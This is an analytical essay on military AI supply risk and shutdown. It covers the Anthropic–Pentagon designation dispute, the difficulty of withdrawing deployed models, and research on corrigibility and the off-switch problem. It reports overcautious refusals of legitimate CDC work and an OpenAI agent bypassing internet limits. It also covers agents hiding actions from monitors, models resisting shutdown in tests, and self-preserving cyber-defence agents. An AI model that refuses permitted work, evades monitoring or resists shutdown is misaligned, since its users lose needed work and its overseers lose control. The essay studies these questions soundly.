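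| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The differences in the first three rows come largely from the statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The disagreement about speech is harder to explain by the statutes. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin concluded that he was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court concluded that Anthropic had shown no connection between its speech and the exclusion.

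Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as requiring the same kind of malice as the older one. In her view, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading has some support in the text, since sabotage and malicious functions head the list and "manipulate" comes at the end. The majority's reading also has support, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's view of motive, almost any of them could become a supply chain risk once it disagreed with the Pentagon over a contract.

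On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. It is less clear how far the ban reaches among contractors. Under the standard clause that Mayer Brown (2026) describes, contractors and all their subcontractors must check a government website for exclusion orders at least every three months, and then look for the excluded products in what they supply. But Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted its order on that website.

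### What each side's evidence was about

In much of the argument, one side answered a claim about one kind of interruption with evidence about another. Anthropic's strongest evidence was about remote access, and nobody rebutted it. But proving that a company can't reach a deployed model doesn't show what the company trained the model to do before delivery.

The Pentagon could point to an actual failure involving trained refusals. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. This was a false stop, since the researchers were entitled to do the work. The appeals court treated the episode as support for the Pentagon's fears. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly with the government to fix the problem.

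Both judgments seem fair but limited. The episode shows that limits meant for the public can block legitimate government work. It provides much less evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic adapted for national security customers, and none about sabotage. Evidence of how often Claude Gov refused military users' requests would have been far more useful, but neither ruling appears to rely on any. Ramasamy said that, apart from the argument over terms, government customers had given only positive feedback.

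The real-time telephone call that Michael described concerned a contract term. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer had ignored the policy, Claude would have kept working. The Pentagon still had a reasonable complaint. Armed forces generally keep their contracts, so the policy could stop an officer from using Claude because the officer obeyed it. That officer may have to wait for a company executive to pick up the phone during an operation.

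Michael said that in a second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another Pentagon supplier. According to Steptoe's summary of the appeals ruling, Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms, and this may be the same incident. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. At most, the incident is evidence that Anthropic might one day object under its contract.

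The evidence on ending supply mostly favoured Anthropic. It had offered an orderly handover and never threatened to withhold support at short notice, so far as the court record shows. The government, not Anthropic, eventually broke off the relationship.

### Suppliers that did cut a military user off

Other companies have used powers that Anthropic lacked. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX was declining to start a service rather than shutting one off, because Starlink had never been active there.

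Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had gone further that same month. According to its sources, he ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and the troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this is the clearest case of what the fourth premise describes, because Musk, a private supplier whom nobody had elected or appointed to direct the war, interrupted a military operation at a time he chose.

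SpaceX can do this because every message passes through its satellites. In February 2026 it used the same control to block Russian users in Ukraine, this time to Kyiv's advantage. A buyer can remove a supplier's control over an AI model by running a copy on its own base, but a terminal on that base still depends on SpaceX's satellites. To avoid that dependence, the buyer has to pay for a second communications service or build its own.

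Microsoft's case is closer to Anthropic's because it began with a contract term. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records, without looking at the customer's data, and found support for parts of the report. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

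The contract term had no visible effect until journalists told Microsoft what its customer was doing. Microsoft could then enforce it because the data and the AI services were on its own servers. But the interruption may have done the customer little harm, because The Guardian reported that the customer had already moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic objected to a similar use, but on a closed Pentagon network it would have had no server to switch off and might never have learned of a breach.

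These cases support the fourth premise for services that a supplier runs itself, but not for a model that the customer has copied onto its own network. They also show that a supplier's stop isn't always a false stop. Whether Microsoft interrupted legitimate intelligence work or an abuse depends on one's view of the surveillance. People who favour a supplier's right to stop usually have cases like this in mind.

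### What other AI companies accepted

Hegseth's January instruction covered all the department's AI contracts, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. The press reported in February that xAI, which makes the Grok models, had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon breaking with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. On paper, these limits are close to the two exceptions that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over.

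The difference may lie in who interprets the limits. If a contract defines its limits by existing law and policy, the government can loosen them by changing the policy or reinterpreting the law. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was writing about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, so his judgment needs independent support.

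OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has kept more technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI should therefore be the greater risk by the test in Michael's memo, which was whether a supplier might interfere in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon still accepted the arrangement, which suggests that it cared more about a supplier's claim to decide which uses are acceptable than about any ability the supplier might have to switch off its models, although it may also have judged OpenAI less likely to do so.

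A government that fears interruption can guard against it and still let its own commanders stop the system. It can run its own copy of the model on a network the supplier can't reach, with a contractual right to keep using that copy after the relationship ends. It can also test whether new versions refuse the kinds of work it does, and reject those that do. Wei and Shu's proposal to treat models as replaceable parts would help with all four kinds of interruption if a replacement is ready. Keeping a second model ready costs money, but the 180 days the Pentagon gave its staff to remove Anthropic's products are some indication of how long an army without one might be in difficulty.

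## Why a deployed model is hard to withdraw

If an army runs a model where the supplier can't reach it, the supplier can't interrupt the army's work, but it also can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A carmaker that finds a brake fault can write to every owner, who then goes without a car for a day or so. Recalling a model from a classified network is harder. The people who know about the flaw may be unable to tell each other, any replacement needs testing, and the users may no longer be able to do their work without the model.

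### A flaw found after delivery

Suppose a model on a closed network reads intelligence reports and extracts the coordinates of buildings. When a report mixes two map systems, the model sometimes gives the position of the house next door. The testers missed this because all their sample reports used a single map system.

If an analyst is the first to notice an error, the supplier doesn't find out automatically, because it can't see what users ask. The report that exposed the error is probably classified, so the analyst can't email it to the company. Someone has to find a company employee with the right clearance, or describe the error without the secret details, which may be the ones an engineer needs to reproduce it. Other units that use the model won't know about the error either unless the department warns them.

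If the supplier notices the problem first, perhaps because a commercial customer complained, it can warn the Pentagon, but the supplier doesn't know which offices give the model such reports or what they did with the answers. Many defence contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, but a wrong answer may not count as a cyber incident if no intruder was involved.

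Once a model is deployed, the supplier can't repair it remotely. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that in the Anthropic case the government stopped claiming that the supplier could do this. The operator can switch the model off, stop giving it reports that contain coordinates, or go back to an earlier version, which may have the same flaw. A lasting correction requires a new version, which the Pentagon has to test.

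Estimates of how long replacing a deployed model takes vary widely. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Military Times reports in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. A corrected version of an approved model should take closer to 30 days. But that leaves little time to find out how the new version fails, and Kane and Chaudhry think the 30-day limit defeats its own purpose because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified.

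The delay matters because errors accumulate. Suppose the network handles 50,000 requests a day and the flaw causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 requests. Users would then get one such error every two days on average.

| Time until the flawed model is out of use | Expected dangerous errors |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.06 |
| 30 days | 15 |
| 180 days | 90 |
| 18 months | about 270 |

A commander can avoid nearly all of these errors by switching the model off at once, but then has to do without it for just as long.

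Withdrawing a model does not remove what it has already produced. Pentagon officials often used Claude to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A brief with the wrong coordinates would stay on file. To find it, the department would need a record of what the model wrote and who used it.

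### What a host can do in hours

A supplier that hosts a model can withdraw it without its customers' help, as Anthropic did with two commercial models in June 2026. The supplier can also monitor for problems. In August, after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company described a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

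The next month's incident took longer to stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether staff should stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Monitoring can also miss actions altogether. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Still, stopping an agent on a classified network would probably take far longer than it took OpenAI.

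OpenAI then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting it act through other software, for example by searching a database.

No published account says whether this pause affected government users. OpenAI ended it on 1 October, after 11 days, and said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That suggests the pause covered only OpenAI's own use of the models, but the September statement had no such limit. A government office that relies on a hosted model should want its contract to state whether such pauses apply to it, because a pause that is sensible for the supplier could be a false stop for the office.

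### When the work depends on the model

A system is practically irreversible if its owner can technically stop it, but the work has come to depend on it so heavily that stopping it would do serious damage. This is a matter of degree, and it can happen without anyone designing the system that way.

A deployed model can become hard to withdraw when an office has too few staff to do the same work without it. A defence official said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is one person's impression, but suppose an office of three analysts, each working eight hours a day, had the same experience. They would complete 72 tasks a day with the model and six without it. If the office had promised its commanders 72, switching off the model would mean breaking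 that promise or finding another 33 analysts.

A model is also hard to withdraw because staff build software and habits around it. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but staff then have to rebuild everything they had connected to the old one. They also have to learn how the new model fails, so a hurried withdrawal can introduce new errors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

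### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best available test of how hard it is to withdraw a deployed model. On 6 March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors also had to stop using the products in their defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with "no viable alternative".

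The order came a week into the war that began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Central Command was using Claude through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform made by the data company Palantir. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Claude helped to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn said that Claude had no connection to weapons and worked more like a chatbot. Switching it off would therefore have left the weapons working but slowed the choice of targets, in a campaign that was moving more than twice as fast as the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

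On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff told Reuters they had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Some delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

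Accounts differ on how far removal had got by the autumn. On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, 33 days after Davies' deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. These sources were anonymous, and Michael had a policy to defend. The two accounts could be compatible if Maven had switched its main model but kept Claude available, though neither side has said so.

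Michael was less definite in November, when he left open the possibility that the Pentagon was using Claude for purposes other than war. Asked on CNBC whether it was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Some of Claude's work may remain in a system after Claude is removed. Maven contained instructions and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. There may also be copies that the people responsible for removing Claude don't know about. In October WIRED reported that a contractor working for Accenture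 had connected a personal Claude Code agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations were without merit.

The seven months from order to announcement probably overstate how long an urgent recall would take. The Pentagon was removing Claude because of a contract dispute, and many users thought it the best model they had. They would presumably have given it up faster if it had been directing bombs to the wrong targets. But a dangerous flaw wouldn't have made a replacement available any sooner. The department could have switched Claude off on the first day of the war, but it chose to keep using a product it officially considered a security risk, which is good evidence of practical irreversibility.

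### Reporting flaws to the Pentagon

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in October 2026 that would deal with part of the communication problem. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a significant vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is "material". At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had given was still accurate and complete.

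This would help when the supplier finds the flaw first. In the example of the misplaced coordinates, the company would have to tell the Pentagon even if no customer had been harmed and no hacker was involved. But the seven days don't start until the company knows the flaw is material, and a company that sees only its commercial users may not realise that a small error in an address could kill someone. Seven more days would also mean three or four more dangerous errors at the rate assumed above.

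The reporting duties that Vincent describes fall on suppliers, so they would do little to help the analyst who notices the flaw first. The Pentagon would need its own procedure for warning other units and cleared employees at the supplier. It would also need to name someone who can order the model's withdrawal when the warning arrives.

### Making models replaceable

Wei and Shu's design is meant to make withdrawal easier. It converts each model's answers to a standard format before other software uses them, so that software doesn't come to rely on one supplier's quirks. The state keeps the rules about approvals and forbidden uses in its own layer, outside the model. The state can also keep a particular version of the model, return to an earlier one, or run the system in a reduced mode if no model is available. Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether the mission can continue if a supplier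 changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

The test is good, and the Pentagon would have done badly on it in March. But the design is conceptual, and nobody has tried it in a military headquarters. The right to keep a version also protects an army from changes it doesn't want, but makes it easy to continue using a version with a known flaw.

Ownership is another difficulty. Wei and Shu want the state to own the layer around the models, but Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon can replace Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven and still be unable to replace Maven itself.

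Even with a well-designed system, staff need to practice working without the main model. A headquarters could switch it off for one day every three months and do the work with a second model or by hand. Staff would find out which tasks fail and which supposedly separate software depends on the model. Four days a year is about 1 percent of the working time of an office that never closes, and less output than that would be lost if the second model works well. The exercise would also maintain manual skills, which the CISA guidance on infrastructure recommends for similar reasons.

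### The cost of a second supplier

To keep a second model ready, the Pentagon has to pay for it, certify it and train people to use it, and it may be worse than the first. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. More suppliers also mean more testing. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say its capacity to evaluate them did not grow to match. Eight poorly tested models could be more dangerous than one that the testers understand.

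Whether a second model is worth the expense depends largely on how likely a withdrawal is. Suppose the office of three analysts keeps a slower second model, which needs 30 minutes for each task. If the first model is unavailable for 180 days, the office completes 48 tasks a day instead of six, or 7,560 more in total. If the chance of such a withdrawal is one in ten each year, the second model adds an average of 756 completed tasks a year, about 3 percent of the office's normal output. If the chance is one in 100, it adds 0.3 percent, and the office might reasonably decide not to keep a second model.

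This calculation treats every task as equally valuable, which favours the objection. Hegseth announced the phase-out of Claude the day before the war with Iran began, so staff had to start replacing it when their work mattered most. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of having a second supplier outside emergencies. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, so the second supplier isn't always worse, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

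The Pentagon can most easily justify a backup model for work such as targeting and missile warning, where the alternative is to keep running a model that its operators know is flawed. For such work, two well-tested models from different suppliers would be more useful than eight that the Pentagon hasn't had time to evaluate, provided the two don't share a flaw. An office that uses AI to edit its prose doesn't need a backup, because it can wait several months for a replacement.

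## AI systems that act to avoid being stopped

A headquarters that has a second model ready can still fail to switch off the first one if the first one resists. Designers may have built in this resistance to prevent an enemy from switching the system off, or the system may have developed it as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Designers who build in resistance can include exceptions for their own side, but they can't do that if they don't know the resistance exists.

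### Cyber-defence agents that hide

A NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries spent 2016 to 2019 designing software of this kind, called an autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent (AICA), according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). The agent would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone, find enemy malware there and destroy or weaken it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest description.

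They assume that in a war with a technically capable enemy, some malware will get into NATO's systems. They also assume that jamming or the crew's own radio silence will often cut the vehicle off from the specialists who could remove it. The crew probably won't have the skill or time to remove it themselves, and a drone has no crew. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) adds that sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking the vehicle's communications with its monitoring centre, so a message that appears to come from the centre may come from the enemy.

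Malware built to face a defensive agent will try to find and delete it. The design therefore calls for an agent that remains on the vehicle, avoids detection, resists compromise and works without outside help. Kott and colleagues write that it should be "mindful of the need to exercise self-preservation and self-defense".

In one example, a technician connects a maintenance computer to a parked vehicle, and malware spreads from it to the vehicle's management system. When the malware starts scanning for other systems to infect, an agent detects this and alerts the agents elsewhere on the vehicle. By the time the malware tries to take over the radio, the agent there has set the radio to reject configuration changes made without the special privileges used for system recovery, so the attack fails.

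The same defence would block a technician who lacked those privileges and wanted to change the radio's settings. Like a weapon that requires authenticated commands, such an agent can distinguish its owner from an intruder only by credentials. If the malware has stolen the credentials, or the owner has lost them, the agent will protect itself against the wrong party. An agent that hides from malware on the same computer may also be hard for a technician to find.

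Kott and colleagues do keep several kinds of human control:

- A controller on the vehicle or elsewhere can observe the agent, direct it, change its actions and update its software.
- The agent reports data on request, so that the controller can judge whether to trust it.
- It may delete or quarantine software only under set rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it resides.
- It may copy itself to another computer only on a friendly network, and only under exceptional conditions of military necessity that someone has specified beforehand.

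These are sensible limits, but the first applies only when "circumstances permit", and the agent is meant for situations where they don't. The requirements also don't include an explicit shutdown command, though the power to direct the agent and replace its software presumably covers shutting it down. If a master agent on the vehicle controls the rest, one command to it might stop them all. Kott and colleagues also describe a network of equals with no master, in which agents cut off from the others can go on protecting their part of the system. This network is harder for an enemy to disable, but it is also harder for the owner to stop, because a stop command has to reach every agent separately.

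By 2023 Kott was arguing that people shouldn't intervene while an agent is fighting malware. He compares someone who does to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and will probably do worse than the car. People are even less suited to cyber-defence, he argues, because events move too fast and produce too much data for them. He wants supervisors to watch the agent's behaviour instead and then, without taking it offline, change its goals and constraints or give it new examples to learn from. In exceptional cases the agent may need to contact a controller, enter a fail-safe mode or self-destruct.

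This is a good argument against overrides, where a person has to choose a better action than the agent's, but it is weaker against stops. A supervisor who sees an agent deleting the vehicle's navigation software doesn't need to know how to fight malware to see that the agent should stop. Kott acknowledges that an agent may break the computer it is protecting, and says this risk has to be weighed against the losses if the agent does nothing.

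No one knows how well any of this works in practice. Kott and colleagues knew of no agent with these abilities when they wrote. The 2023 book describes a prototype that could respond to an attack with a defensive action, which is far less than a fleet of such agents would have to do in combat.

### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

A system can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and has a 10 percent chance of being switched off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch working and 1 if it disables the switch first. A program that picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch, unless doing so lowers its score by more than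 0.1.

This reasoning applies only to a system that can plan around its own off switch, which the guidance module in an attack drone cannot do. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that simple agents are easy to program to shut down. It becomes harder when a system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it or building a copy without one.

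Researchers disagree about how often capable systems would acquire such resistance. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that agents tend to avoid shutdown, because avoiding it is the better choice under most rearrangements of an agent's values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that what happens under most rearrangements reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. That seems right, since engineers don't pick a system's goals at random. The same paper argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and that showing an AI system would avoid shutdown does not show that it would pursue its goals to a catastrophic end.

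In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers staged these situations, so the results don't show how often deployed models would do the same. They also don't show whether the models were protecting a goal or were too literal in following an instruction to finish their task.

The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, told a conference about a drone that had to find and destroy enemy air-defence missiles, with a human operator giving final permission. In his story, the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken, according to Air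 Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). He described the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) had no details of its origin.

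The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, though Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. It illustrates an argument that Soares and colleagues had made eight years earlier. If a system gains by resisting and its designers penalize one method, it has a reason to look for another. They thought it unwise to build a system that searches for ways around its creators, even if the search is likely to fail. Giving Hamilton's drone points only for approved strikes wouldn't necessarily make it safe either, because it would then gain by misleading the operator into approving them.

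The drone gains from destroying the tower only if it is programmed to continue its attack after losing contact, since this removes the only obstacle to scoring. If it must fly home instead, destroying the tower ends the mission and scores nothing. Armies want drones to continue after losing contact so that jamming cannot stop them. In a system able to plan around its operator, this behaviour would also create a reason to break contact.

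### The five conditions of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues tried to describe a system with no such reasons at all. They consider an AI that always chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own scoring rule, and ask what the rule must be like if the AI has a shutdown button. They list five conditions:

1. If someone presses the button, the system has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
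3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems, or successors to itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition is needed because a system that gained by being switched off might do something harmful to make people press the button. The fifth excludes a system that is safe because it never does anything.

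In their model, the system acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. They prove that the system will give up some of its score to prevent the press if shutting down on command scores too little, or to cause the press if it scores too much.

For example, suppose that normal work scores 100 and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. The system can reduce that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, but this lowers its score for normal work to 95. If shutdown scores 50, honesty has an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, while deception has 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5. Once shutdown scores more than 77.5, honesty has the higher expected score. If the system can also raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, again lowering its work score to 95, doing so beats honesty once shutdown scores more than 112.5. Between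 those two values, the system scores best by leaving the probability at 0.3.

The safe range narrows as the penalty for interference shrinks. If each trick lowers the system's score by 0.1 instead of 5, shutdown has to score between 99.55 and 100.25. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the shutdown score equal to the best score available without shutdown, which is 100 here, so that the system is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Programmers would have to work out that number correctly. The model also assumes that they can specify what a safe shutdown is, an assumption Soares and colleagues call unrealistic.

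A system's indifference to shutdown is also fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a version in which the system is compensated for shutdown only once it reaches a state where someone could press the button. The system lets people stop it if avoiding that state would leave it slightly worse off, but it would dismantle the button if it could gain a little by reusing the parts.

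Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all five of their conditions. The online post *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this* describes a 2019 paper with a proof that a particular agent meets those five and a sixth, but only within stated boundary conditions.

Corrigibility is attractive to a military buyer because, as Nayebi (2026) notes, designers only have to keep the system open to correction rather than specify all of human values. But the 2015 conditions assume that the programmers correct the system. For a model on a military network, the programmers work for the supplier, and the Pentagon wanted to keep the supplier from being able to switch the model off.

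### Thornley's shutdown problem

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the same difficulty through an agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his setting, in which an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Each choice affects the chance of shutdown.

Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. They include these:

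- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It satisfies a weakened form of the independence axiom, a standard rule about how preferences between gambles should fit together.
- It plans by backward induction, which means working out its last decision first and reasoning back to the present.

Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent compares the futures that each choice might lead to and acts on its preference. It prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do more good while running, and causes the button to be pressed if it expects to do better switched off. These assumptions are fairly ordinary standards of rational choice, so the result suggests that an agent can resist shutdown without reasoning badly. But the result applies only to agents that meet the assumptions, and nobody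 has shown that today's language models do.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the problem as three demands. The system must shut down safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, must neither block nor force that activation, and must otherwise do its job well. The last two tend to conflict because a capable agent can usually recognize that shutdown would interfere with its job.

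One possible way out, as that title suggests, is to build an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has no preference between some pairs of outcomes, which is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds careers in law and music exactly equal will choose law for an extra $100 a year, but someone who just has no preference between them may not be swayed by $100. An agent that lacked a preference between running and shutdown in this sense would avoid the problem with indifference, because it wouldn't dismantle its button for a trivial gain. The theory can't settle whether engineers can train a real system to have such gaps in its preferences and to keep them.

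### Learning to avoid the operator

A system may also learn to avoid being shut down without reasoning about shutdown, because avoiding interruption earns it more reward in training. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

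Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. They show that whether a system is safely interruptible depends partly on how it learns. Q-learning, a common method, rates an action by the best thing the system could do next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. Another method, Sarsa, rates an action by what the system actually does next, including anything the operator forces it to do, so it must be modified to be safely interruptible.

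Their proof for Q-learning depends on three demanding conditions. The designers must have chosen the right reward, so the proof doesn't cover the faults that an operator might most want to stop. During training, the probability that the system obeys an interruption can rise towards 1 but must stay below it, because constant interruptions would keep the system from learning enough. The system must also be able to get from any situation to any other, as a warehouse robot can when it goes back indoors. A weapon can't undo an explosion, so the guarantee fits a simulator, where the weapon can start again, better than it fits combat.

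They also want only people who use the methods its designers specify, such as a digitally signed message, to be able to interrupt the system. This protects it against forged commands as long as the signature is secure. The result therefore doesn't cover a system whose designers didn't authorize the operator to interrupt it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take another approach and give the system a reason to value the off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

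- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by keeping its off switch, because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot doesn't know.

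Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad. If the robot is already certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that the human will stop it by mistake.

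People do make mistakes, so the game also has a version with an unreliable human. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, waiting is better when

(variance of its estimate) × (sensitivity of the human's decision) > (size of its average estimate) × (chance that the human overrules it).

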